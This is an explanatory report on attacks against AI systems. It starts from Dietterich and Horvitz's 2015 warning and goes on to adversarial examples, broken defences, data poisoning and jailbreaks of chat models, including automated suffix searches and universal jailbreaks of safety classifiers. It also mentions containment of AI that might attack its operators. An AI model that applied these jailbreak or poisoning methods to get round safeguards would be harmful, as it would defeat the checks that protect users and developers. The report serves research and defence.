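# Cyberattacks on AI systems: the 2015 warning and what became of it

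## What the 2015 warning said, and the terms it needs

A cyberattack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a deliberate attempt by an outsider to make the system misbehave, give up information or stop working. Some attacks go through the ordinary software around the AI, while others exploit the fact that the system learned its behaviour from data. In 2015 Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz listed cyberattacks among a few dangers they wanted their field to deal with soon. Dietterich, a professor at Oregon State University, was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. Horvitz, a past president, directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond.

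Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) published the warning twice, first on 26 January as *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, a body that promotes computing research. Over the previous year, several famous people had warned that AI might threaten humanity. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted to draw attention to more immediate risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, and what they called the Sorcerer's Apprentice, a system that follows a command literally and does harm. On cyberattacks, they wrote that AI algorithms are "no different from other software in terms of their vulnerability", a line that Wladawsky-Berger (2017) quotes in an essay on AI's risks.

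Dietterich and Horvitz reworked the text for the October issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015) lists five risks instead of three, adding the difficulty of passing control between people and machines and the effect of automation on jobs and wealth. They now called AI algorithms "as vulnerable as any other software", meaning at least as vulnerable, whereas January's wording had meant equally vulnerable. They also warned that AI systems expose "new attack surfaces", because adversaries could change a system's behaviour by manipulating its training data or the "preferences and trade-offs encoded in utility models".

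An attack surface is the set of all points at which an adversary can influence a system. For a web server it includes the network connections, the passwords and every file that the server will open. Dietterich and Horvitz added two entries for AI. Training data is the collection of examples from which a system learns. A utility model is a table or formula that gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and the system picks the action with the highest expected score:

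Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Anyone who edits U can redirect the system without breaking anything. Suppose a route planner calculates each route's total as its minutes plus w times its risk, and takes the route with the lowest total. One road takes 20 minutes and has a risk of 1, and another takes 12 minutes and has a risk of 3. With w = 10, the totals are 30 and 42, so the planner takes the slow, safe road. If an intruder changes w to 1, the totals become 21 and 15, and the planner takes the dangerous road, even though its code is unchanged and correct.

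Dietterich seems to have come to this view gradually, though a few interviews are thin evidence of what he thought. Notes by GiveWell (2014), a charity evaluator that spoke with him in April 2014, record him worrying instead about criminals using AI, for instance in malware that mutates over time. A March 2015 release from Oregon State University has him making much the same point, about people who use AI to attack other computers. By September he was describing attacks on AI itself. At a conference of DARPA, the US military's research agency, he described a "training-set poison" attack, in which an adversary contaminates the data behind a learning algorithm so that the finished model serves the attacker, according to FedScoop's *Why AI’s future is risky (but not scary)* (2015). He still spoke of criminals in the video that accompanied the October article, Communications of the ACM's *Rise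 of Concerns about AI*, where he explained the danger by saying that AI is software and that criminals can attack software.

### What the article proposed, and what it left out

The remedies in the October article were mostly security work already under way. Dietterich and Horvitz pointed to cybersecurity projects funded by US agencies and companies, to machine learning that detects the fingerprints of malware, and to "new layers of reflection" that would detect abnormal behaviour inside a system. In the last idea, which they had sketched in their passage on bugs, a supervising process monitors the system's behaviour, compares it with the designer's core intentions, and steps in or raises an alarm when the two diverge. They also wrote that before anyone puts AI in charge of high-stakes decisions, there must be confidence that it can survive a large-scale attack.

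These remedies suit the old attack surfaces better than the new ones. A malware scanner detects hostile code, which a poisoned training set need not contain. Self-monitoring is more promising, but the monitor needs a standard to check against. If that standard comes from the utility model, anyone who tampers with the utility model also corrupts the monitor.

One writer also doubted that anyone could build such a monitor. Their post on the forum LessWrong, now titled *(misleading title removed)*, quotes the January version's call for systems that watch themselves for signs of "bugs, cyberattacks, or failures" of understanding. The writer objected that AI systems were notoriously bad at noticing when they had gone wrong, and that useful self-monitoring in real-life conditions was far beyond the state of the art.

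The passage on cyberattacks also has no citation, and none of the article's ten references concerns the subject. Two are about monitoring software and robots while they run. The others range from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to inequality, crowdsourcing and an online protein-folding game. The references in a three-page opinion column prove little about what its authors knew, but they gave readers who took the warning seriously no way to find the existing research on attacks on learning.

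The passage omits one route of attack. An attacker can leave the training data and the utility model alone and feed the finished system a deceptive input. Dietterich and Horvitz came closest to this under programming errors, where they asked that cars and home robots perform well on "surprising or confusing inputs". But they were describing inputs that confuse the system by accident, not ones an attacker designed.

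### The research agenda of the same year

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gave a longer list of safety problems. It was the article behind an open letter that nearly 7,000 people signed, including Dietterich and Horvitz. It divided work on robust AI into four areas. Verification is about whether the builders met their formal specification, and validity is about whether it was the right specification. Control is about whether people can still correct the system once it is running. Security is about "how to prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties".

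That definition is broad enough to include poisoned data, but the near-term research under it is narrower. The main example is SAFE, a DARPA programme to build hardware and software without the flaws that attackers usually exploit, such as the Heartbleed and Bash bugs. Heartbleed, which came to light in 2014, was a missing length check in a popular encryption library that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. It did not involve machine learning, and neither did the best-known car hack of 2015, the remote takeover of a Jeep that July through the vehicle's conventional software. Russell and colleagues discussed machine learning in their security section as a tool that defenders could use to spot intrusions, analyse malware and search code for flaws. They added that networked AI systems would have to manage their trust in one another.

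Their reference list is many times longer than the October article's, but it also contains no work on outside attacks against learning systems. The closest entry is a 2015 paper by Bill Hibbard on the risk that an agent will corrupt its own reward generator.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a companion document from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter, comes closer. Its 137 references include the key result on hostile inputs, a 2013 paper in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. The survey cites the paper once, in the chapter on control, in a question about the "discontinuity/instability" of deep learning. It treats the result as a matter of reliability and does not mention it in the chapter on security.

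The long-term part of the agenda treats the AI itself as a possible adversary, which Dietterich and Horvitz had not done. Russell and colleagues wrote that if validity and control remain unsolved, it may be useful to build "containers" for AI systems that could behave badly in the open. Security research would then include defence against attacks "from within a system as well as from external actors". The survey spends several pages on the idea, covering software, psychological and hardware containment, tripwires, and the detection of an intent to deceive.

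Together, the agenda's two security sections cover an outsider who exploits an ordinary bug and, in the longer term, a system that attacks its operators. Neither covers an outsider who manipulates what the system has learned. The agenda also classes an intruder who rewrites a system's preferences as a security problem, but it puts the similar case of a system that tries to "manipulate or directly control" its own reward signal under validity, alongside the difficulty of aligning the system's values with those of people.

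### How a model learns, and where an attacker gets in

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, say an email, into an output, say a verdict of spam or not spam. What the function does depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters, of which a large model has billions. Nobody sets them by hand. The developer chooses a loss, a formula that measures how far an output lies from the right answer, and a training procedure then searches for parameters that make the total loss over the training examples small. In the notation of Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, with examples xᵢ, right answers yᵢ and loss ℓ, the finished model is

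f* = argmin Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where "argmin" stands for the function f that gives the smallest sum.

For neural networks, the search follows the gradient, a list of slopes that shows how fast the loss changes with a small change in each parameter. For example, a model with one parameter w might predict wx and be trained on a single example with x = 2 and correct answer y = 6. At w = 1, the model predicts 2, and the loss, here the squared error, is 16. The slope is 2(wx − y)x = −16, so the loss falls as w rises. Raising w by a tenth of the slope's size, to 2.6, brings the prediction to 5.2 and the loss to 0.64. Training repeats such steps over many examples.

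No step in this procedure checks where the examples came from. If an attacker changes the right answer from 6 to −6, the same arithmetic changes w from 1 to −2.2, and the code still runs as its author intended. Someone who breaks into conventional software usually looks for a place where the program doesn't do what its author intended, but this attack works by changing the data.

Many learning methods also assume that future inputs will come from the same source as the training data, which statisticians call stationarity. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) treats the failure of this assumption as central to the subject, because an attacker with some control over either set of data can easily break it.

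The January claim that AI systems are "no different from other software" was therefore at best half right. They have all the weaknesses of other software and some of their own. The US standards agency NIST now starts from this view. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces attacks on AI to its statistical, data-based nature and places them "beyond the threats faced by traditional software systems".

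### Threat models, security and alignment

No system is secure against everyone. A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker who can only send mail to a spam filter is weaker than one who can edit its training archive, and a defence that stops the first may do nothing against the second.

In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the training algorithm and often some or all of the training data. They preferred to overestimate the attacker, which is common practice in security research. They also set out the limits on the attacker that matter, including the share of the training data the attacker controls and whether the attacker can choose the labels (the correct answers attached to the examples) or only the examples. The attacker may have no control over the labels when people carefully label the data by hand.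 An attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is hard to interpret without a statement of what the attacker knows and controls. Dietterich and Horvitz named two things that an attacker might change but did not specify the rest of the threat model.

In this report, a security problem is a failure caused by an adversary who is not authorised to direct the system, which is close to the definition Russell and colleagues gave. An alignment problem is a failure in which the system itself pursues or does something that its developers and users did not intend.

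In an example from the October article, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car takes the order literally and drives at 125 miles an hour. That is an alignment problem, which Dietterich and Horvitz listed under the Sorcerer's Apprentice. If the car drives at 125 because an intruder has turned down the weight on safety in its utility model, it is a security problem. The two problems differ in who or what caused the behaviour. Because the speed is the same in both cases, an investigator may have to look inside the system, or into its history, to find the cause.

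### The classification of 2006

In 2006, nine years before the warning, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, classified possible attacks on learning systems by three criteria.

The first concerns when the attacker acts. A causative attack changes the training process by influencing the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and uses other means, such as probing the model with inputs to see what it lets through.

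The second concerns the damage. An attack on integrity makes the system accept something hostile as harmless. An attack on availability makes the system wrongly accept hostile inputs and reject harmless ones so often that it becomes useless, and its owners may switch it off.

The third axis is how specific the attack is. A targeted attack aims at one input or a small set, while an indiscriminate one succeeds if any input from a broad class gets through. The authors treated this as a spectrum. Taking the two ends of each of the three axes gives eight classes of attack, which the 2010 paper illustrates with a spam filter.

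| | Integrity | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During training | The attacker sends innocent-looking mail built from the words of a planned spam message, so that the retrained filter lets the real one pass | The attacker mixes ordinary words into spam, so that the retrained filter blocks normal mail |
| During use | The attacker disguises the spam until the filter misses it | The attacker floods an inbox with unwanted replies |

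Each cell has a targeted version, with one chosen message or one victim, and an indiscriminate version, where any of several will do.

Besides classifying attacks, the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues discusses the earliest theory they knew of, a 1993 result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li on how much tampering a learner can tolerate. In general, a learner can keep its error rate within ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples. For an error rate of 10% the limit is about 9%, and for 1% it is just under 1%.

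Barreno and colleagues then worked through one attack of their own. Their detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its past data and accepts whatever falls inside as normal. It retrains as new data arrives, but only on points it already considers normal. The attacker wants it to accept a point well outside the sphere. The best strategy is to place points at the edge of the sphere, on the line towards the target. The average shifts, the sphere moves with it, and the attacker places more points at the new edge.

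If N earlier points hold the sphere in place at the start, then moving it by D radii takes at least

N(e^D − 1)

attack points. With 1,000 earlier points, one radius costs the attacker about 1,700 points and three radii about 19,000. The precaution makes the attack expensive without preventing it. A tighter sphere raises the price, because the distance counts in radii. This is a deliberately naive detector, and the authors chose it because they could solve it exactly, so the figures do not carry over to a modern neural network.

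They called the part of the paper on defences speculative. They suggested penalising complicated models, adding randomness, hiding information from the attacker, and testing each retrained model on a set of known intrusions. They also saw a drawback that remains today. The more a model relies on its designers' prior knowledge, the less an attacker can influence its training, but the less it can learn from honest data.

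In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues adopted the split between causative and exploratory attacks in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a paper about a then-popular kind of classifier. It appeared three years before Dietterich used the word "poisoning" at the DARPA conference. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

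The scheme needs extending to fit present-day systems. Integrity and availability leave out attackers who want to extract private information or put a capable model to forbidden uses, so Vassilev and colleagues add privacy and misuse. The scheme also has no clear place for Dietterich and Horvitz's second example, since an intruder who edits a stored utility model neither supplies training data nor probes the finished product. The most useful way to order the routes of attack is still by when the attacker acts. Altered inputs arrive during use, and poisoned data during training. Tampering with preferences can happen at either stage. Prompt injection, in which a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction, also happens during use, and an attacker can attempt it without access to the model.

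## Inputs altered to make a trained model err

Dietterich and Horvitz left deceptive inputs out of their warning, although Horvitz had helped build one of the first systems affected by them. In 1998 he and three colleagues published a spam filter that learned from examples which words indicate junk mail. *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, cited that filter and reported that such filters worked well at first. Spammers then learned to add innocent words to their messages and to break up incriminating ones with punctuation.

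The spam filter gives each word a weight, the logarithm of how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer who knows the weights can leave the sales pitch alone and add words with strongly negative weights until the total falls below the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues simulated this on the archive of a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The filter originally missed 94 of the 481. It missed all of them when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms.

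Dalvi and colleagues responded by treating filtering as a game. The filter works out how an ideal spammer would disguise each message, and checks whether an innocent-looking email could be the result. This brought the misses back down to 93 when the spammer added words, and to 164 when the spammer used synonyms. But the calculation assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer doesn't expect the filter to adapt. When they ran the game for many rounds, it never reached a stable state. Words that the spammer overused became suspicious, the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again.

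An attacker can make a model err without having access to it. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two kinds of filter on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to detect, probably because spammers were already using them. But adding 150 or fewer words that are common in news reports or online discussions and rare in spam got half of the blocked spam through, even when the spammer had no access to the filter. If the spammer could send test messages and see which ones arrived, 30 words were enough. Nine well-chosen words got spam past the more accurate filter and 29 got it past the other, though finding such words took more than 60,000 test messages. The only remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often, in the hope of moving faster than the spammers.

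### Changes too small to see

A person who reads the doctored spam can tell that someone has added words to it. With pictures, the change can be invisible. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x that a network f classified correctly and looked for the smallest change r that would produce a wrong label of their choice:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = the chosen label

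"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported that a small change could make a network misclassify an image, and that such a change was found for every image tested in every network studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.65% of the brightness range. The paper named these altered inputs adversarial examples.

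Two results suggested that this was more than a quirk of one network. Random noise did far less harm than the calculated changes. A network still recognised about half of a set of handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while a much smaller calculated change reduced its accuracy to zero. Images altered to fool one digit classifier also caused errors in others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair, and some fooled a network trained on entirely different examples.

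Later researchers mostly fix the size of the change and ask how much damage it can do. With δ for the change, ℓ for the loss and y for the right answer, the attacker solves

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The condition on the right means that no input value may change by more than ε. For a picture, ε might be 8 steps on the 255-step scale of each pixel's colours. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the data to raise the loss, the reverse of training, which changes the parameters to lower the loss on fixed data. The earlier one-parameter model, which predicts wx, had a squared error of 0.64 after one training step, with w = 2.6, x = 2 and a correct answer of 6. The slope of that error with respect to x is −4.16, so lowering x raises the error. At x = 1.9, it is about 1.12.

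Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a method that needs only one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ)

The symbol ∇ₓ ℓ stands for the slopes of the loss, one for each input value. The attacker uses only the sign of each slope and moves that value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

The method came with an explanation of why tiny changes do so much, which is that their effects add up across the many inputs in a picture. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker changes every input by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 0.01 to each input, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1, though no single input has changed noticeably.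 If the direction of each change were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.01. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, even the calculated attack would shift the score by only 0.01.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to these attacks because engineers design them to behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues cited the success of their one-step attack, which uses only a linear approximation. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a strong network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. On photographs, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change a label.

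### Training on the attack

An obvious defence is to train the network on altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues generated fresh adversarial examples throughout training and gave them half the weight in the loss. The error rate on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. For comparison, they also tried adding random noise during training, which hardly helped.

This protects against a single method of attack, and the attacker may have a better one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore put the worst allowed change into the goal of training itself:

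min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence. If the whole expression is close to zero, no change within the limit can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes several small gradient steps and, after each one, moves the input back within the limit if it has gone outside. To check whether it was missing much stronger attacks, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around a few images. It ended at many different altered images, but they all had similar losses. This is good evidence that gradient methods won't find a much stronger attack, though it can't exclude an isolated worst case that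 no gradient leads to. At larger values of ε, networks trained with the one-step method resisted the narrow set of examples that method produces, but had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

Adversarial training made networks more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' network was 95.2% accurate after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it was 87.3% accurate on unaltered pictures and 45.8% accurate under their strongest attack, with ε = 8/255. They called this result significant "but still far from satisfactory". Adversarial training also took much more computation, because every training step first required a seven-step attack.

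Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in some problems the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose each input contains one strong clue that points to the right answer 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak clues. Each weak clue is mostly noise, with an average of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak clues shrinks the noise to 0.01, so a classifier that goes by the sign of their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak clue by 0.06 in the wrong direction, far less than its normal noise, moves the average to −0.03 and makes the classifier wrong more than 99% of the time.

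In this setting, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that relies on the strong clue alone gets 95% with or without an attack. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues assumed a task in which accuracy and robustness conflict, and human vision suggests that recognising objects in real pictures may not be such a task.

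Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into the ordinary error and a boundary error, which counts inputs that the model classifies correctly but would misclassify after some change no larger than ε. Their training method puts a separate weight on the boundary error, so the developer can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up in exchange for robustness.

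### The record of broken defences

Adversarial training is slow and reduces accuracy, so researchers proposed many alternatives, most of which failed under serious attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none offered a mathematical guarantee. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the defences completely and one partially, under the threat model each paper had set. Tested on their own, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. The two that survived both used adversarial training, one of them the version by Mądry and colleagues.

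The seven defences that failed all made it hard to compute a useful gradient, which stopped the standard attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Some added a processing step with no usable gradient, such as one that cleans up the image before it reaches the network. Others randomised the input or the network, so that the gradient changed each time it was computed. Still others ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit.

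An attacker can counter each of these tricks. A cleaning step returns roughly the image it received, so the attacker can run it normally but treat it as doing nothing when calculating the gradient. The attacker can counter randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. These attacks are called adaptive because they are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. The papers' own evaluations had mostly shown that attacks designed for undefended networks no longer worked.

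Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a hidden gradient. For instance, if a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack, or if an attacker who can change the input without limit still can't reach 100% success, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons. The list became a test that authors could pass, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that a defence can show none of the signs and still seem strong because its gradient is hidden.

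The pattern was already visible in 2017, when Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen defences, even though most of their authors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Carlini gave a later example in a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A defence from a top computer-security conference had 92% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, and its authors' own attack apparently raised it to 100%. An attack should lower accuracy, so the increase meant this one was working in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

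One reason for the record is that an attacker has to find only one change that works, while a defender has to show that none exists. Another is that researchers test their own defences, and once an attack has failed they have little reason to keep looking for one that succeeds.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was set up to make the comparison fairer. It runs the same set of strong attacks on every entry and lowers a score when someone finds a better attack. One entry went from 71.28% to 64.20% that way. In April 2026 its figures for CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8/255 or very slightly less, included these:

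| Entry | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under the best known attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best entry from 2024, top of the table | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 22 percentage points between Mądry and colleagues' model and the end of 2020, and by about 8 since. No entry from 2025 or 2026 had taken the lead. The loss in ordinary accuracy has shrunk much more. The top entry is only about one point below the undefended network in the table, though the comparison favors the top entry, which is a larger network and trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

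Perfect robustness may be the wrong target, because an attack within the limit can sometimes make a small picture ambiguous. The top entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024), which also reports how well people classified the 2,629 attacked test pictures that its network got wrong. People were about 25 points less accurate on these than on the unaltered versions. If they classified all the other attacked pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90%, close to the ceiling that the paper's scaling laws predict for networks. The study was small and the assumption is generous, so this is a rough upper estimate, but it still leaves a gap of some 17 points between people and the network.

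All these numbers concern one type of attack. Real attackers can rotate an image, cover part of it with a patch or alter a physical object such as a road sign. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR.AI, defending against one type of change can weaken protection against another, and no defence works against unrestricted changes except on toy problems.

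### Why the changes work

The linear explanation accounts for how small changes add up, but less fully for why the same changes fool separately trained networks. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas, Tsipras, Mądry and colleagues proposed an answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They defined a feature as any pattern in the input that helps to predict the label. Some features, such as the shape of a cat's ears, survive a small change to the pixels. Others are faint patterns that do correlate with cats, even in pictures the network has never seen, but that an attacker can reverse without anyone noticing. Ordinary training selects only for accuracy, so the network learns to use both kinds. The weak clues in Tsipras and colleagues' proof are features of the second, fragile kind.

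Ilyas and colleagues began their main experiment with ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. For each one, they chose a class at random and altered the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. Then they changed the label to match. A picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled a cat, so most of the labels in the new training set looked wrong to a person. They trained a fresh network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels. It classified about 63% of them correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

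In a stricter version, they gave every picture the label of the next class, so every dog was labelled a frog. What a person sees in these pictures now consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the fresh network still got about 44% of the unaltered test pictures right. Only the tiny alterations could have taught it what a frog looks like, so they must have contained information useful for recognising real frogs.

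This would also explain transfer, since networks that learn from similar data pick up the same fragile features. It also changes what a defence has to do, because on this account the network is doing what its training selected for and has no fault to repair. It uses evidence that people don't use and wouldn't want it to rely on.

The online journal *Distill* published several replies that August. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network but didn't transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real pictures, which showed that some adversarial examples are just bugs. Gabriel Goh found that some robust features had leaked into the training set in the random version of the experiment, so the 44% is better evidence than the 63%. Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn to classify real pictures from another network's mistakes on unaltered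 pictures, so the experiment may partly show one network copying another. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that bugs exist but argued that fixing them would not eliminate adversarial examples. Nakkiran's result fits that position, because his examples needed a special construction, while those produced by standard attacks tend to transfer.

Later work questioned whether people can't see the features. *Distill*'s contributors had mostly looked at alterations one at a time, and a single alteration looks like static. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the alterations that many different networks produce for the same picture. The static cancelled out, and recognisable shapes emerged, such as the outline of a frog. This suggests that some of the information is meaningful to people but too faint or noisy to notice, though the paper doesn't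 rule out other causes. An earlier study along the same lines, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), cites several groups' finding that, after adversarial training, the changes that fool a network look more meaningful to people. Such a network seems to rely less on patterns that people ignore.

Evidence from the board game Go counts against the idea that the problem will disappear as systems become more capable. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person, using less than 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo by making legal moves that led it into positions it misjudged. The same strategy beat other strong Go programs. Go should favour the defender, because a Go program is built to withstand an opponent.

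### From pictures to prompts

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request. As with an adversarial example, the attacker searches for an input on which the model's training fails, without changing the model itself. However, the attacker can't change a word by a small numerical amount, because a language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The attacker can only replace one token with another.

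*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, a June 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues, examined why automatic text attacks mostly failed against chat models at the time. To find out whether the models were robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases in which they knew from brute-force search that a successful input existed. The attacks usually missed it, so their failure against chat models was little evidence that those models were robust. Some chat models also accept pictures, and for these the researchers could use gradients on the pixels, as in earlier attacks. Slightly altered images reliably made these models produce abusive text that they would normally avoid.

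The following month, Andy Zou and colleagues published a better text attack. Their program searches for a suffix, a string of tokens that gets a model to comply when a user adds it to the end of a forbidden request. It starts with a meaningless suffix and measures how likely the model is to begin its answer by agreeing. It then uses gradients to choose token replacements that might raise that likelihood, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. By searching over many requests and more than one openly available model, Zou and colleagues found suffixes that worked on requests outside the search. Some also worked on commercial models whose parameters they couldn't see, though the success rate varied widely between models. Szegedy and colleagues had already found this kind of transfer among digit classifiers, and it was now a practical way to attack a product.

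Most of these suffixes look like gibberish, which makes them easier to filter. But a jailbreak can be any text, including a long, readable story that leads up to the request. An altered picture has to look unchanged for the attack to count, so ε limits the change. Jailbreaks have no such limit, so there is no agreed set of inputs on which a defence should work.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini contrasted image models with language models. An image model's goal of giving an altered image its original label is easy to write down. But nobody has a formula that equals 1 whenever an answer contains instructions for a bomb and 0 otherwise. Attacks on language models instead try to make an agreeable opening more likely, and if one fails at that, some other wording may still succeed. A questioner suggested that text might be easier to defend, because a prompt offers far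 fewer choices than a million continuous pixel values. Carlini agreed that it might, but thought it would be hard to know. Carlini could judge a new image defence within two days, and didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model.

Javier Rando, Carlini, Tramèr and a colleague made the argument at length in February 2025, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They added that researchers often test commercial systems whose makers can change them at any time, so others can't repeat the results. People also still find jailbreaks that automatic searches miss. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack, as it often did with pictures, and researchers have no standard strong attack to run as a check. That October, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks had broken twelve recent defences against jailbreaks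 and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Without such a standard attack, developers can at least measure how much work a jailbreak takes. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Over 3,000 hours of attempts by 183 people produced no universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. But that prototype refused too many harmless requests. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more permissive version online as a public challenge with eight levels. Within a week four participants had passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

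## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning changes the model itself, unlike attacks that alter only the inputs to a trained model. Dietterich and Horvitz named it in 2015 as the first of two new attack surfaces. The theory behind it dates to 1985, when the computer scientist Leslie Valiant extended his mathematical model of learning to cases where an adversary supplies some of the examples.

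### What a small share of bad data can do

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any learning problem, a learner can guarantee an error rate of ε only if the attacker's share of the training examples, β, is less than ε/(1 + ε). Equivalently, ε must be greater than β/(1 − β), so if an attacker controls 1% of the data, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 0.01/0.99, or about 1.01%.

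The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data. Suppose a mail filter has to learn which messages a user wants. In the first situation, the user wants invoices but not coupons, and the wanted mail is 90% letters and 10% invoices. In the second, the user wants coupons but not invoices, and the wanted mail is 90% letters and 10% coupons. The filter receives 110 messages labelled "wanted", 100 of them honest and 10 added by the attacker. The attacker adds coupons in the first situation and invoices in the second, so either way the filter receives 90 letters, 10 invoices and 10 coupons. The attacker does the same with the unwanted mail. Whatever rule the filter learns, it will misjudge a tenth of the wanted or of the unwanted mail in at least one of the two situations. The attacker needed 10 messages in 110, which is 0.1/1.1, exactly the bound for an error of 10%.

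A larger sample has the same proportions, so it doesn't help, and neither does a faster computer. Random mistakes are much easier to deal with than an attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt and how. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy if every label has the same chance of being wrong and that chance is below one half.

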